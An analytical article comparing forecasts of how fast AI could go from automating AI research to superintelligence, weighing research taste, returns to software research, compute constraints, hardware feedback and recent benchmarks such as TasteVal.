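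AI 2027 puts superintelligence another 1.25 tenfold steps beyond the point where AI makes research progress 250 times faster. Those steps would multiply the speedup by about 18, but AI 2027 uses 8 instead to allow for shrinking gains, which brings the total speedup to 2,000 times.

The calculation squares the survey's answer, which magnifies any error in it. If the gap in taste were 2 instead of 3.25, the SIAR's multiplier would be 100, and if it were 6.25, nearly 1,000. It is also hard to know what the eight friends had in mind. Star researchers tend to get more chips and better colleagues, so some of what looks like taste may come from those resources.

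The calculation also assumes that taste can improve far beyond that of the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that ability seems to have a long upper tail, with no sign that the top researchers are close to a limit. They guessed that the best researcher across a thousand or a million Earths might need only a tenth as many experiments as the best today. That is roughly the SIAR. They thought an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at choosing experiments. They called part of this argument "highly speculative". Differences among people are weak evidence about future AIs, though it would be a strange coincidence if the best living researcher had reached the limit.

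### How research taste can make up for missing chips

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. If one researcher needs 50 experiments to find a useful improvement and another needs 10, the second gets five times as much out of the same chips. In the AXRP interview, Lifland defined taste this way, as a multiplier on experiment compute. He expected that any very fast takeoff would come mostly from better taste, because the supply of chips soon limits the gains from faster coding.

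As an illustration, suppose that in an equation like Davidson's, experiment compute accounts for a fifth of the tasks in software research and rho is still −0.5. Unlimited AI labour could then raise output at most 25-fold, because any further gain would need more experiments. If better taste doubled the value of each experiment, the limit would rise to 50-fold with the same chips.

AI 2027's multipliers rise in this way after the SAR, from 25 to 2,000. None of this 80-fold increase comes from extra chips or a larger workforce. Davidson's simulation allows for some advantages of AI workers, such as faster thinking, but keeps experiment compute as a separate input. Whether taste can improve fast enough to keep progress accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

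### The objection from Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it can be made faster. If the part that can't be sped up takes 10% of the time, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. Some critics concluded that AI research must have a similar limit, because some of the work, such as collecting data from people, will be hard to automate.

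Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. If carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and AI couldn't speed it up, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of two. But if AI chose experiments that were ten times as valuable, progress could be much more than twice as fast. They also expected AI-generated data to replace much of the data that now has to come from people.

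They are right about the logic. Davidson's formula can also exceed Amdahl's limit, even without better research taste. His lower limit is Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − x), where x is the share of tasks automated. When 90% of tasks are automated, the lower limit is 10 and his upper limit is 1,000. The upper limit is higher because extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the tasks that aren't automated, which Amdahl's law assumes it can't do at all.

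This reply doesn't address every delay. If an experiment takes a month and its result is needed to choose the next one, even perfect taste allows only twelve rounds a year. AI could make each round more informative or find a quicker experiment that answers the same question, but both depend on taste. The reply therefore works for the SIAR only if taste can improve as much as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected.

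### The objection that compute drives progress

A stronger objection is that chips, rather than researchers, have driven most AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed several versions. Training compute may matter far more than algorithms, or experiment compute far more than the number or quality of researchers. Algorithmic progress may mostly consist of adapting to bigger training runs. Or, by the time AI can do all the research, algorithms may be so close to perfect that only more chips can help.

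The AI 2027 team agreed that compute is important and said their multipliers already allow for it. As evidence that researchers matter too, they cited their survey, which estimated that if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best, it would make algorithmic progress about six times as fast as if they were all at its median level, with the same compute. They also cited the very high pay of top researchers and the continued improvement in models at a fixed cost. They doubted that AI would be near any physical limit on learning when it automated research, partly because human brains have known inefficiencies.

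The survey is their most relevant evidence, but it consists of eight people's guesses. High pay doesn't show that taste varies threefold, because even a small difference in skill can justify it. If a company spends $10 billion a year on chips, a researcher who makes those chips 1% more useful is worth $100 million a year. Models have improved at a fixed cost, which is good evidence that algorithms matter. But this doesn't show what drives better algorithms, because companies added researchers and experiment compute over the same years. It also doesn't rule out that the best new algorithms only work, or only get discovered, at larger scale.

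Davidson, too, took the shortage of experiment compute seriously. His disagreement with Kokotajlo and Lifland is about how much a fixed supply of chips slows research, and neither side had direct measurements of this for their forecasts.

### 200,000 workers against ten trillion

The size of the AI workforce explains little of why AI 2027 predicts a faster takeoff. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, 200,000 copies of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would do as much work as 1.5 million of the best human researchers.

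Davidson's best-guess requirements would allow about ten trillion copies, according to Open Philanthropy's summary, or 50 million times as many. Even a millionth of them would be hundreds of times the number of people who worked on software for the most advanced AI in 2023.

The surplus would be smaller if training took less compute, but under Davidson's main assumptions labour is no longer scarce at full automation. Another trillion AI researchers would add very little, because they would all be waiting for the same experiments. In AI 2027 the workforce is far smaller, and the multiplier keeps rising because each researcher gets better.

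### Testing the assumption about taste

In the AXRP interview published in August 2026, Lifland said that almost nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. Two months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this.

The test separates research taste from coding. The model being tested acts as the researcher, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions but never writing the code. A fixed coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports the results. The researcher gets 40 hours on a single H100 chip, and up to 120 hours in total, to do as well as possible on one of eight open-ended problems, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model.

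Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coding agent and chips. At least two experts attempted each problem, and models were compared with the best attempt. A model that reaches the same score with half the chip time has a multiplier of 2. The multiplier measures something very close to what AI 2027 depends on, the amount of progress a researcher gets from a given amount of experiment compute.

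Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while a human expert cost $9,123.

This supports the idea that AI can learn taste and use it to save chips. If the trend continued, the multiplier would reach 10 a little over six months after Opus 5.5. But that would not amount to a SIAR, which needs ten times the taste of the *best* researchers on the hardest problems. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that putting their trend into the AI Futures Project's model would move Kokotajlo's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that every part of taste improves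 as fast as the part they measured.

Their other results show slower progress. The quality of the final result, ignoring chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. AI has become much quicker at matching an expert's final result, but has improved more slowly at surpassing it. The slower trend may be the better guide to a takeoff that has to go far past human researchers.

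Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 of the AI researchers' final answers. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and most combined or tuned known methods. The human experts' answers contained no new components either, so the problems may be too small to require any.

More thinking also seems to help, which matters for whether labour can replace chips. When the researchers forced the older Claude Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments, it used chip time about 1.4 times as efficiently to reach the same score, but cost 53% more to run. The efficiency gain could be chance, since the 95% range runs from 0.86 to 2.18. AI is also getting better at predicting an experiment's result, which would let it skip some experiments. Models have closed about half the gap between predicting a repeat of the last score and the best possible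 prediction. At the current pace they would close 90% of it in late 2030.

One important reason the problems were easier than work at a leading company is that the AI could see its score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the fall might be due to chance. The experts had also been able to see their scores, so they too might have done worse without them. The test also runs one experiment at a time on one chip, while companies run many at once on thousands. Most importantly, the AI is given a problem and doesn't have to decide which problems are worth solving.

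The AI company Anthropic tested something closer to that choice in 2026. Its benchmark, TASTE, has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model in the original tests agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. The experts may be wrong about some pairs, but a model with superhuman taste would probably agree with them more often.

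Epoch AI has tried models on its own work, which is messier than either test. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff, and the two leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

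The November test included newer models, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that still none of the six met the standard a research group expects of its staff, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch studies AI trends and doesn't train frontier models, so performance on its tasks is weak evidence of how well a model can choose training experiments. A model could write Epoch's reports poorly but still be excellent at improving algorithms. However, Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concluded that AI can't yet do so, based on early evidence from a separate Epoch test that dealt with AI research directly.

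Neither TasteVal nor Epoch's trial measures a progress multiplier. That would require comparing a whole company's software progress with and without AI, and few researchers are now willing to work without it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR worked around this problem by randomly giving people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asking them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This result compares two AIs on one coding-heavy task. It also measures human hours, not compute, so a company short of compute for experiments could save all those hours and still have to wait for its results.

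## Whether software progress alone keeps accelerating

Better software helps AI researchers make the next improvement sooner, but each improvement also uses up an idea that was easy to find. If the speedup outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating after the first burst until software nears some limit, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, progress slows down. AI 2027's takeoff depends on acceleration, because the company in its scenario gets no new training compute and its progress multiplier still has to rise from 5 to 2,000.

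### The feedback loop

Davidson and Houlden describe the loop with three equations, adapted from the economics of growth:

dS/dt = a × R<sup>λ</sup> × S<sup>1 − β</sup>

R = L<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>1 − α</sup>

L = d × S

S is the level of software and dS/dt is how fast it improves. R is research input, which combines the labour of AI researchers, L, with experiment compute, C. The number of chips is fixed, so C is constant, as are a and d. The last equation feeds software progress back into research, since software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour.

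The three parameters limit how much that labour achieves. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.5 for α, the share of research that depends on labour rather than experiments; 0.6 for λ, which accounts for researchers working at the same time partly duplicating each other's work; and 0.25 for β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose software efficiency doubles. The extra labour makes research 2<sup>0.5 × 0.6</sup> = 2<sup>0.3</sup> times as fast, or 23% faster. But ideas are now harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>0.25</sup> times as much research, or 19% more. Research speed grows slightly more than the amount of research needed, so the next doubling takes about 3% less time.

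To get the general rule, call the exponent on the gain p, so that p = λ × α. It is the number of times the pace of research doubles when labour suddenly doubles, and it is below 1 because of duplicated work and scarce experiments. The returns to software research, r, are p / β. One doubling of software then multiplies the time to the next by 2<sup>β − p</sup>, which is the same as

2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>

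The advantage of r is that researchers can estimate it from history. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. If a field has used a million hours of work, and the next million hours double its software twice, r is 2. Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1, and all doublings take the same time if r is exactly 1.

The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a month and software could improve without limit.

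| r | Ten doublings, p = 1 | The tenth doubling alone, p = 1 | Ten doublings, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 months | 7 hours | 5.5 months |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 32 hours | 6.5 months |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 11 days | 8.6 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 25 months | 4.8 months | 12.8 months |

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and p determines how sharply. With p at 1, raising r from 0.8 to 4 shortens the time from two years to ten weeks. With p at 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's median, the same change in r makes much less difference, because extra labour adds less to the pace of progress and so the pace changes less from one doubling to the next.

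Neither determines the starting speed. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when it improves by as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would be worth. By that measure, they estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, and that full automation of AI research would at first make progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take eleven days. An r below 1 rules out an explosion, but even with r at 0.8, ten doublings would take less than five months, compared with two and a half years at the recent pace.

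If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling and lower r by the same amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and if it starts at 2, it does so halfway.

### Where the values of r come from

AI 2027's figures imply an r of about 4 for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation, total research effort grows from ten years' worth to fifteen on the way to the SAR, or 0.6 doublings. The progress multiplier rises fivefold over roughly the same period, or 2.3 doublings, and 2.3 divided by 0.6 is about 4. The same division gives 2.8 for the step from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher and 1.6 for the step to superintelligence, so AI 2027's returns also fall as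 AI improves.

Davidson's earlier estimate was 2. He and Houlden later used a series of adjustments to reach a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision, from Epoch AI's data | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms also make models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
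| Researchers get no larger clusters to explore | 1.7 |
| Ideas will be harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The fifth row adjusts r for a fixed supply of chips. When researchers get a much larger cluster, they can look for algorithms that work only at that size, and the easy ones haven't been found yet. With chips fixed, they lose this source of easy ideas. Davidson and Houlden estimated the effect by comparing two measurements of progress on the same kind of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed score, which leaves out gains available only at larger scale, and found a doubling every sixteen months. Multiplying an r of 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7. This probably lowers r a little too much, since the cluster needed for a fixed score shrinks over time instead of staying the same size.

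For the last row, they assumed that software is about ten OOMs from its limits and that r falls steadily to zero on the way, losing 0.17 per OOM. Three more OOMs by 2030 would lower r by about 0.5. If AI research were automated in 2027, as AI 2027 assumes, r would fall by only about half as much, to about 1.4, so an earlier date makes acceleration slightly more likely.

Some estimates of r measure slightly different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland's r counts doublings of the progress multiplier, while Davidson and Houlden's counts doublings of software, converted into extra copies. Progress accelerates with both when r is above 1, but a value from one forecast can't simply replace the value in the other.

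AI 2027 starts with ten years of past research and a multiplier of 5. From there, the multiplier would reach 2,000 in eight months if r stayed at 4, in nearly two years if it stayed at 2, and in more than six years if it stayed at 1.2. Yet in Davidson and Houlden's model, with no ceiling, an r of 1.2 gives the same 400-fold rise in about eleven months, because software in that model starts out much easier to double. Much of the apparent disagreement about r therefore depends on each forecast's view of how much research has already happened and how quickly it has improved software.

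### Cheaper AI or better AI

A better algorithm can produce the same AI with fewer chips, or a better AI with the same chips. Choosing which of these improvements to measure matters more than any other step in estimating r.

Researchers can easily measure efficiency at a fixed capability by picking a test score and recording how much training compute it takes to reach that score each year. The 1.4 from computer vision is this kind of measurement. But during a takeoff, a company would use better algorithms to train a more capable AI, since it would have little reason to keep reproducing last month's AI with less compute. AI 2027's estimates of research skill measure that gain in capability directly.

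Davidson and Houlden tried to convert one measure into the other. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model with twice the effective compute. The new model also takes about 30% less compute to run than an equally capable model trained with twice the physical compute, and this saving is worth half a doubling of copies. The rest of the gain comes from the model's greater ability. Small machine-learning experiments suggest the two gains together are worth 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on 2, so r doubles from 1.4 to 2.8 in the table.

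There are good reasons to prefer measuring software progress by capability at fixed compute. The compute needed to reach a given capability can only fall so far, since no algorithm could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one word. Extra copies also have to share the same chips for experiments, while a more capable researcher can learn more from each experiment. For this reason, the AI Futures Project considers copies an unnatural unit and tries to estimate research taste directly.

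The argument for using fixed capability is that it requires less guesswork, which matters here because the choice of conversion factor determines whether progress accelerates. If the other adjustments stay the same in proportion, leaving out the conversion gives an r of 0.6, using 1.7 from the machine-learning experiments gives almost exactly 1, and using 2.5 from the productivity studies gives 1.5. Davidson and Houlden said they gave more weight to the machine-learning experiments, which on their own imply that progress neither speeds up nor slows down.

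Capability at fixed compute seems the right thing to measure, but it has no natural scale, and the best data measure something else. The productivity studies also compare people with one another, so they provide little evidence of how much a further improvement is worth once AI is better than all of them.

### From 65% in 2023 to a full simulation in 2025

In 2023 Davidson estimated a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate on fixed chips after full automation. In the median case, he expected the acceleration to be worth 2 to 3 OOMs. The range that he and Houlden give for r implies a similar 58% chance that progress accelerates at least at first. At their median values, r falls below 1 after a little under two OOMs.

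Their 2025 model then calculates how much progress happens in a year. The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Each run draws four inputs at random.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain in pace from more parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
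| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Their equations would give an initial speed-up of 15. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research by 30<sup>0.5</sup>, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by only 30<sup>0.3</sup>, or 2.8, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. They chose a median of 8 instead, partly because earlier AIs would already have found some of the easy improvements.

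The ceiling is the least certain of the four. Davidson and Houlden began with a person's lifetime of learning, which takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations if a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> a second for 30 years. They assumed that the first AI able to automate research takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train, which leaves four OOMs of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They widened this to a range of two to six OOMs.

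Software could also become more efficient than human learning. A brain has around 10<sup>14</sup> connections but takes in only about 10<sup>9</sup> moments of experience, far less data than AI developers would give a model of that size. An expert also spends much of life learning things that have nothing to do with AI research, often from poor teachers. Evolution had to build the brain out of slow cells that can adjust their connections only locally. Davidson and Houlden guessed how much efficiency AI could gain by avoiding each of these shortcomings and several others. Multiplying their guesses gave four to fourteen more OOMs, but they lowered the upper figure to ten because some of the gains probably overlap.

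Every factor in that list is at least three, so even the low end assumes that every guess is partly right. History provides little support for such large gains. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved by two orders of magnitude in three years, and Davidson and Houlden did not know of a much bigger improvement over any period.

The next table compares their results with a simple calculation in which software progress stays at its initial speed and never reaches a ceiling. Software accounts for about half of recent AI progress, so making three years of progress in one year through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

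| Years of AI progress | Achieved within | Davidson and Houlden | At a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost what the initial speed-up alone would produce. This is partly a coincidence, because runs that accelerate offset runs that slow down or reach the ceiling. But it means that someone who doubts the feedback loop could still accept the 60% chance of three years' progress in one, provided that automation gives research a large enough initial boost.

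At a constant pace, making ten years of progress in four months would require a speed-up of 60, but the largest initial speed-up in any run is 32. The 12% of runs in the full model that progress this fast must therefore accelerate. They are two-thirds of the runs that make ten years of progress within a year.

AI 2027's median, about ten years of progress in thirteen months, falls in that tail, and the model's probability of faster progress is roughly 20%. The ceiling explains part of the difference. In 40% of runs, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, so those runs could not match AI 2027 however large r was.

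They also tested whether the time needed to train each new AI would slow the explosion. In this version, whenever the pace of progress doubles, the company has to halve the length of its training runs, which uses up one doubling of software. The results changed by only a percentage point or two.

The simulation doesn't account for the possibility that new kinds of AI will make today's relation between compute and ability obsolete, or that the current kind will soon stop improving. Davidson and Houlden thought these omissions made very fast and very slow outcomes too rare in the results. They called the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

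### The case that the loop fizzles out

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. They put r near or below 1 when the supply of chips is fixed. In the past, the number of researchers and the compute for experiments grew together, so comparing software progress only with the number of researchers overstates their contribution, since part of the progress came from chips.

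Davidson and Houlden's equations show how large this error could be. If labour and experiment compute had grown at the same rate, and each accounted for half of research input, the returns to labour alone would be half of what the historical comparison suggests. They reduced r by only a quarter to correct for this, from 4 to 3. Halving it instead, then making the same proportional adjustments afterwards, would give a final value of about 0.8. If experiment compute grew faster than the number of researchers, the correct value would be lower still.

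They reply that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew as chips became more plentiful, so companies couldn't do many more of these experiments. If so, the number of useful experiments has stayed nearly constant, and historical data already show what happens when it doesn't grow. They add that improvements made after the main training run need less compute to test.

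This is a reasonable argument for a smaller correction, but how much smaller depends on how well small experiments can substitute for large ones. Companies learn a great deal from small runs, and they did far more of them as chip supplies grew. A reduction of a quarter is a compromise between two extremes that give opposite answers. With no reduction, r would stay at about 1.6.

The equations also favour labour by setting no limit on how much it can speed up research. Doubling a company's labour always speeds up research by the same percentage, however much labour it already has. On the same chips, a million times as much labour would make research 63 times as fast, and a trillion times as much would make it 4,000 times as fast. Davidson's 2023 simulation treated experiments as harder to replace with labour, so extra labour eventually stopped helping. Under that assumption, p and r would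 both shrink towards zero as the AI workforce grew.

Better research taste could still get around this limit, and that possibility is the basis of the model that replaced AI 2027's forecast.

### How the AI 2027 team changed its answer

The AI Futures Model treats coding, experiment compute and research taste separately, and it allows for growth in computing power. To see whether an explosion could happen without more chips, its developers considered a case in which AI has taken over research and only its research taste improves.

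In the AXRP interview, Lifland explained that the answer depends on two numbers:

- **M** is how many OOMs of research taste AI gains for each OOM of software efficiency.
- **Beta** is how many OOMs of cumulative research effort it takes to gain one OOM of software efficiency.

A tenfold improvement in research taste makes each experiment ten times as valuable, so research effort accumulates ten times as fast on the same chips. If M is greater than beta, software progress improves taste by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements, and progress accelerates. The ratio M/beta plays the same role as r in the earlier formula. Each doubling of research speed takes 2<sup>beta/M − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

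With Lifland's median inputs, taste alone does not cause an explosion in the group's newer model. M is 0.248 and beta is 0.315, a ratio of 0.79, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, whereas the AI 2027 forecast had each one taking roughly 30% less time.

The model estimates beta by simulating AI progress from the 2010s onward and choosing the value that fits the historical record. Experiment compute is a separate input, so the calculation doesn't attribute to researchers all the progress that came from chips. This addresses part of Erdil and Barnett's objection, and the median estimate falls on their side of the threshold for software progress alone to keep accelerating.

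M is harder to estimate. The group first used surveys to estimate how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one. It then looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tasks, and assumed that research taste would improve at a similar speed. Taste therefore improves more slowly than in AI 2027. This accounts for most of the change from that forecast, since the new estimate of beta was fairly favourable to a fast takeoff.

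The method has to assume that research taste keeps improving at a similar rate beyond the best people. In a survey of twelve people, the gain from each step up in skill was about the same near the top of the profession as across its upper half. This mildly supports the assumption within the human range, but it is weak evidence about AI that is three times as far above the median researcher as the best living researcher is.

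The runs also vary widely around the median. In 38% of them, M is greater than beta and taste alone is enough to accelerate progress. The full model also gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median, but that is a separate result and the match is a coincidence. Better coding and new chips can make a run fast enough without a taste-only explosion, and a run that does accelerate through taste alone can still start too slowly to match AI 2027.

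### The revised takeoff forecast

In December 2025, Lifland expected a somewhat faster takeoff than the model projected. With his inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because a company with an enormous AI workforce could turn to research that needs fewer experiments, a shift the model doesn't include. He also expected AI to speed up the design and production of chips.

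His median of two years in the AXRP interview is from roughly the same period. The episode came out in August 2026, but Lifland mentions Claude Opus 4.6 in it as a recent release, and the dates he gives for Kokotajlo are from before the group's first update of 2026.

Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff. The AI Futures Project reported that his median inputs took the model from the automated coder to superintelligence in one year. The group considers the taste slope, the speed at which AI improves at research taste, by far the most important input for takeoff. Kokotajlo set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Replacing only that input with Lifland's value lengthened the takeoff to 1.75 years.

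The AI Futures Project changed the model again in August 2026. The model now includes the time training runs take, which slows takeoff, but Lifland also raised his slope to 2.3 because of early results from a test of research taste. He raised his estimate of how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, from 3.7 times to 4 times. M is proportional to the slope and to the logarithm of that ratio, so one can work out roughly what the new inputs imply for taste alone.

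| Inputs | Taste slope | Top researcher against median | M / beta | Each doubling of research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 0.79 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 0.91 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 1.13 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3.0 | 4 times | 1.19 | 11% shorter |

The calculation keeps beta at its December value and omits training time, so the last two columns are only approximate. Even so, two of the three forecasters now seem to lean towards acceleration, though much gentler acceleration than in AI 2027. Kokotajlo's ratio is almost the same as Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2.

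The August update also moved the dates. A reader's comment on it quotes Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything as November 2028. Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the length of a takeoff. Lifland said in the interview that his median dates for the automated coder and for top-expert AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. Long delays at each stage push back the later date more than they lengthen a typical takeoff.

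Lifland's estimates now fall slightly short of the point where taste alone would keep progress accelerating. With his other August inputs unchanged, a taste slope of about 2.5 instead of 2.3 would be enough.

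## How each forecast treats growth in computing power

Even if software progress would slow down with a fixed supply of chips, it can still lead to superintelligence if the supply keeps growing. Davidson's simulation includes that growth and lets AI speed it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland left the growth out. This omission lengthens their takeoff, so it can't explain why they predicted a faster one than Davidson did.

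### Chips in the compute-centric model

The amount of physical computation in the largest training run depends on how much the world spends on chips, what share of those chips the run uses, and how many FLOP a dollar buys. Davidson expected all three to grow quickly after the "wake-up" to AI's potential.

Davidson guessed that global spending on chips would double about every three years. He based this on chipmakers' recent revenue growth, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime, when demand also suddenly exceeded supply.

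The share of chips used in the largest training run could grow much faster at first. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, as of 2023 the share had room to rise by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and Davidson expected 1 to 2 OOMs of room to remain by 2030.

Davidson fitted a model of hardware research to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative spending was growing at about 5% a year, so FLOP per dollar grew at about 25% and doubled roughly every three years. After the wake-up, he expected annual research spending to grow at 17%. If cumulative spending grew that fast, FLOP per dollar would double every ten months, but the growth rate of cumulative spending would take about eight years to pass 10%.

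The table adds up his growth rates as of four years after the wake-up, when his assumptions imply that cumulative hardware spending grows 7.7% a year. Dividing these continuously compounded rates by 2.3 converts them to OOMs.

| Component | Growth rate | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 31% | 0.13 |
| FLOP per dollar | 38% | 0.17 |
| Global spending on chips | 22% | 0.10 |
| **Total once the share has stopped rising** | 91% | 0.40 |
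| Share of chips in the largest run | 72% | 0.31 |
| **Total while the share is still rising** | 163% | 0.71 |

These totals match the 0.7 and 0.4 OOMs a year that Davidson uses in his simple eight-year estimate. The summary inconsistently describes the share as tripling each year and as growing 72% a year. With continuous compounding, 72% growth only doubles the share each year. Tripling it would bring the total to 0.87 OOMs a year, well above Davidson's 0.7, so he must have used 72%.

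Davidson wrote that his hardware forecast "feels a little slow" because companies might more than double their research budgets in one jump. But he doubted that the field could use that much extra money well.

### How AI speeds up the supply of chips

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, separate feedback through software from two kinds of feedback through hardware. AI can design better chips (chip technology) or help factories make more of them (chip production), and either allows more AI to run. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

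Davidson's 2023 simulation already included feedback through hardware, along with a broader economic effect. If automation raises GDP growth in the simulation from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

Hardware progress speeds up mostly in the last few years before full automation. In the median run, the doubling time for FLOP per dollar falls from 3.1 years a decade before full automation to 2.7 years five years before. It then falls to 1.2 years with two years left and to about four months with one year left.

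If only the returns to research mattered, hardware would be more likely than software to accelerate. In Davidson's model, a doubling of cumulative research gives five doublings of FLOP per dollar but only 1.25 doublings of software. The returns to hardware research shrink as hardware nears its physical limits, but hardware's main disadvantage is delay. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, on chips it already owns, but a better chip needs a production line and sometimes a new factory. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this delay as their reason for focusing on software.

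Even after production starts, the old chips dilute the gain. Suppose a company owns 100 chips and buys another 100 each year. If the new ones become twice as good, after a year it has the equivalent of 300 old chips instead of 200, so its computing power is only 1.5 times what it would have been. A twofold software improvement would have doubled the output of every chip at once.

Expanding production doesn't require new scientific ideas, so it need not slow down as ideas get harder to find. It does require machinery, electricity and construction, which AI can plan quickly but can't complete without physical work. Davidson's simulation assumes that AI is adopted instantly, which probably makes the economic feedback too strong near the end. However, it also leaves out research done by AI in fields other than AI and chips, which could raise GDP.

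GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that builds on Davidson's, relies more on the wider economy. As Kokotajlo and Lifland describe it, software research in GATE depends on investment, so a gain in software efficiency doesn't directly lead to more research. Takeoff is slower than in Davidson's model, though AI reaches full automation a little earlier. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend this emphasis by noting that research and development explains only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. Most of the rest comes from giving each worker more capital.

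Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that most of AI's economic value may well come from uses other than research, but that automated research could still produce huge new capabilities in a short time. This seems right, because how much research contributes to the economy is a separate question from how fast it can improve AI.

### What happened when the growth rates were updated

Davidson's growth rates were soon out of date. In his original interactive model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. A rerun in early 2025 used newer data from Epoch AI, in which physical training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, these raised the growth of effective compute to about 12-fold a year. Faster algorithmic progress and faster growth in physical compute each account for about half of the increase.

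The next table shows how long it would take to cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude at several constant rates, before AI speeds anything up.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Time to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Original interactive model | 2.5-fold a year | 10 years |
| Updated growth rates | 12-fold a year | 3.7 years |
| Updated software growth, physical compute growing 1.25-fold | 3.75-fold a year | 7 years |
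| Updated software growth, physical compute fixed | 3-fold a year | 8.4 years |

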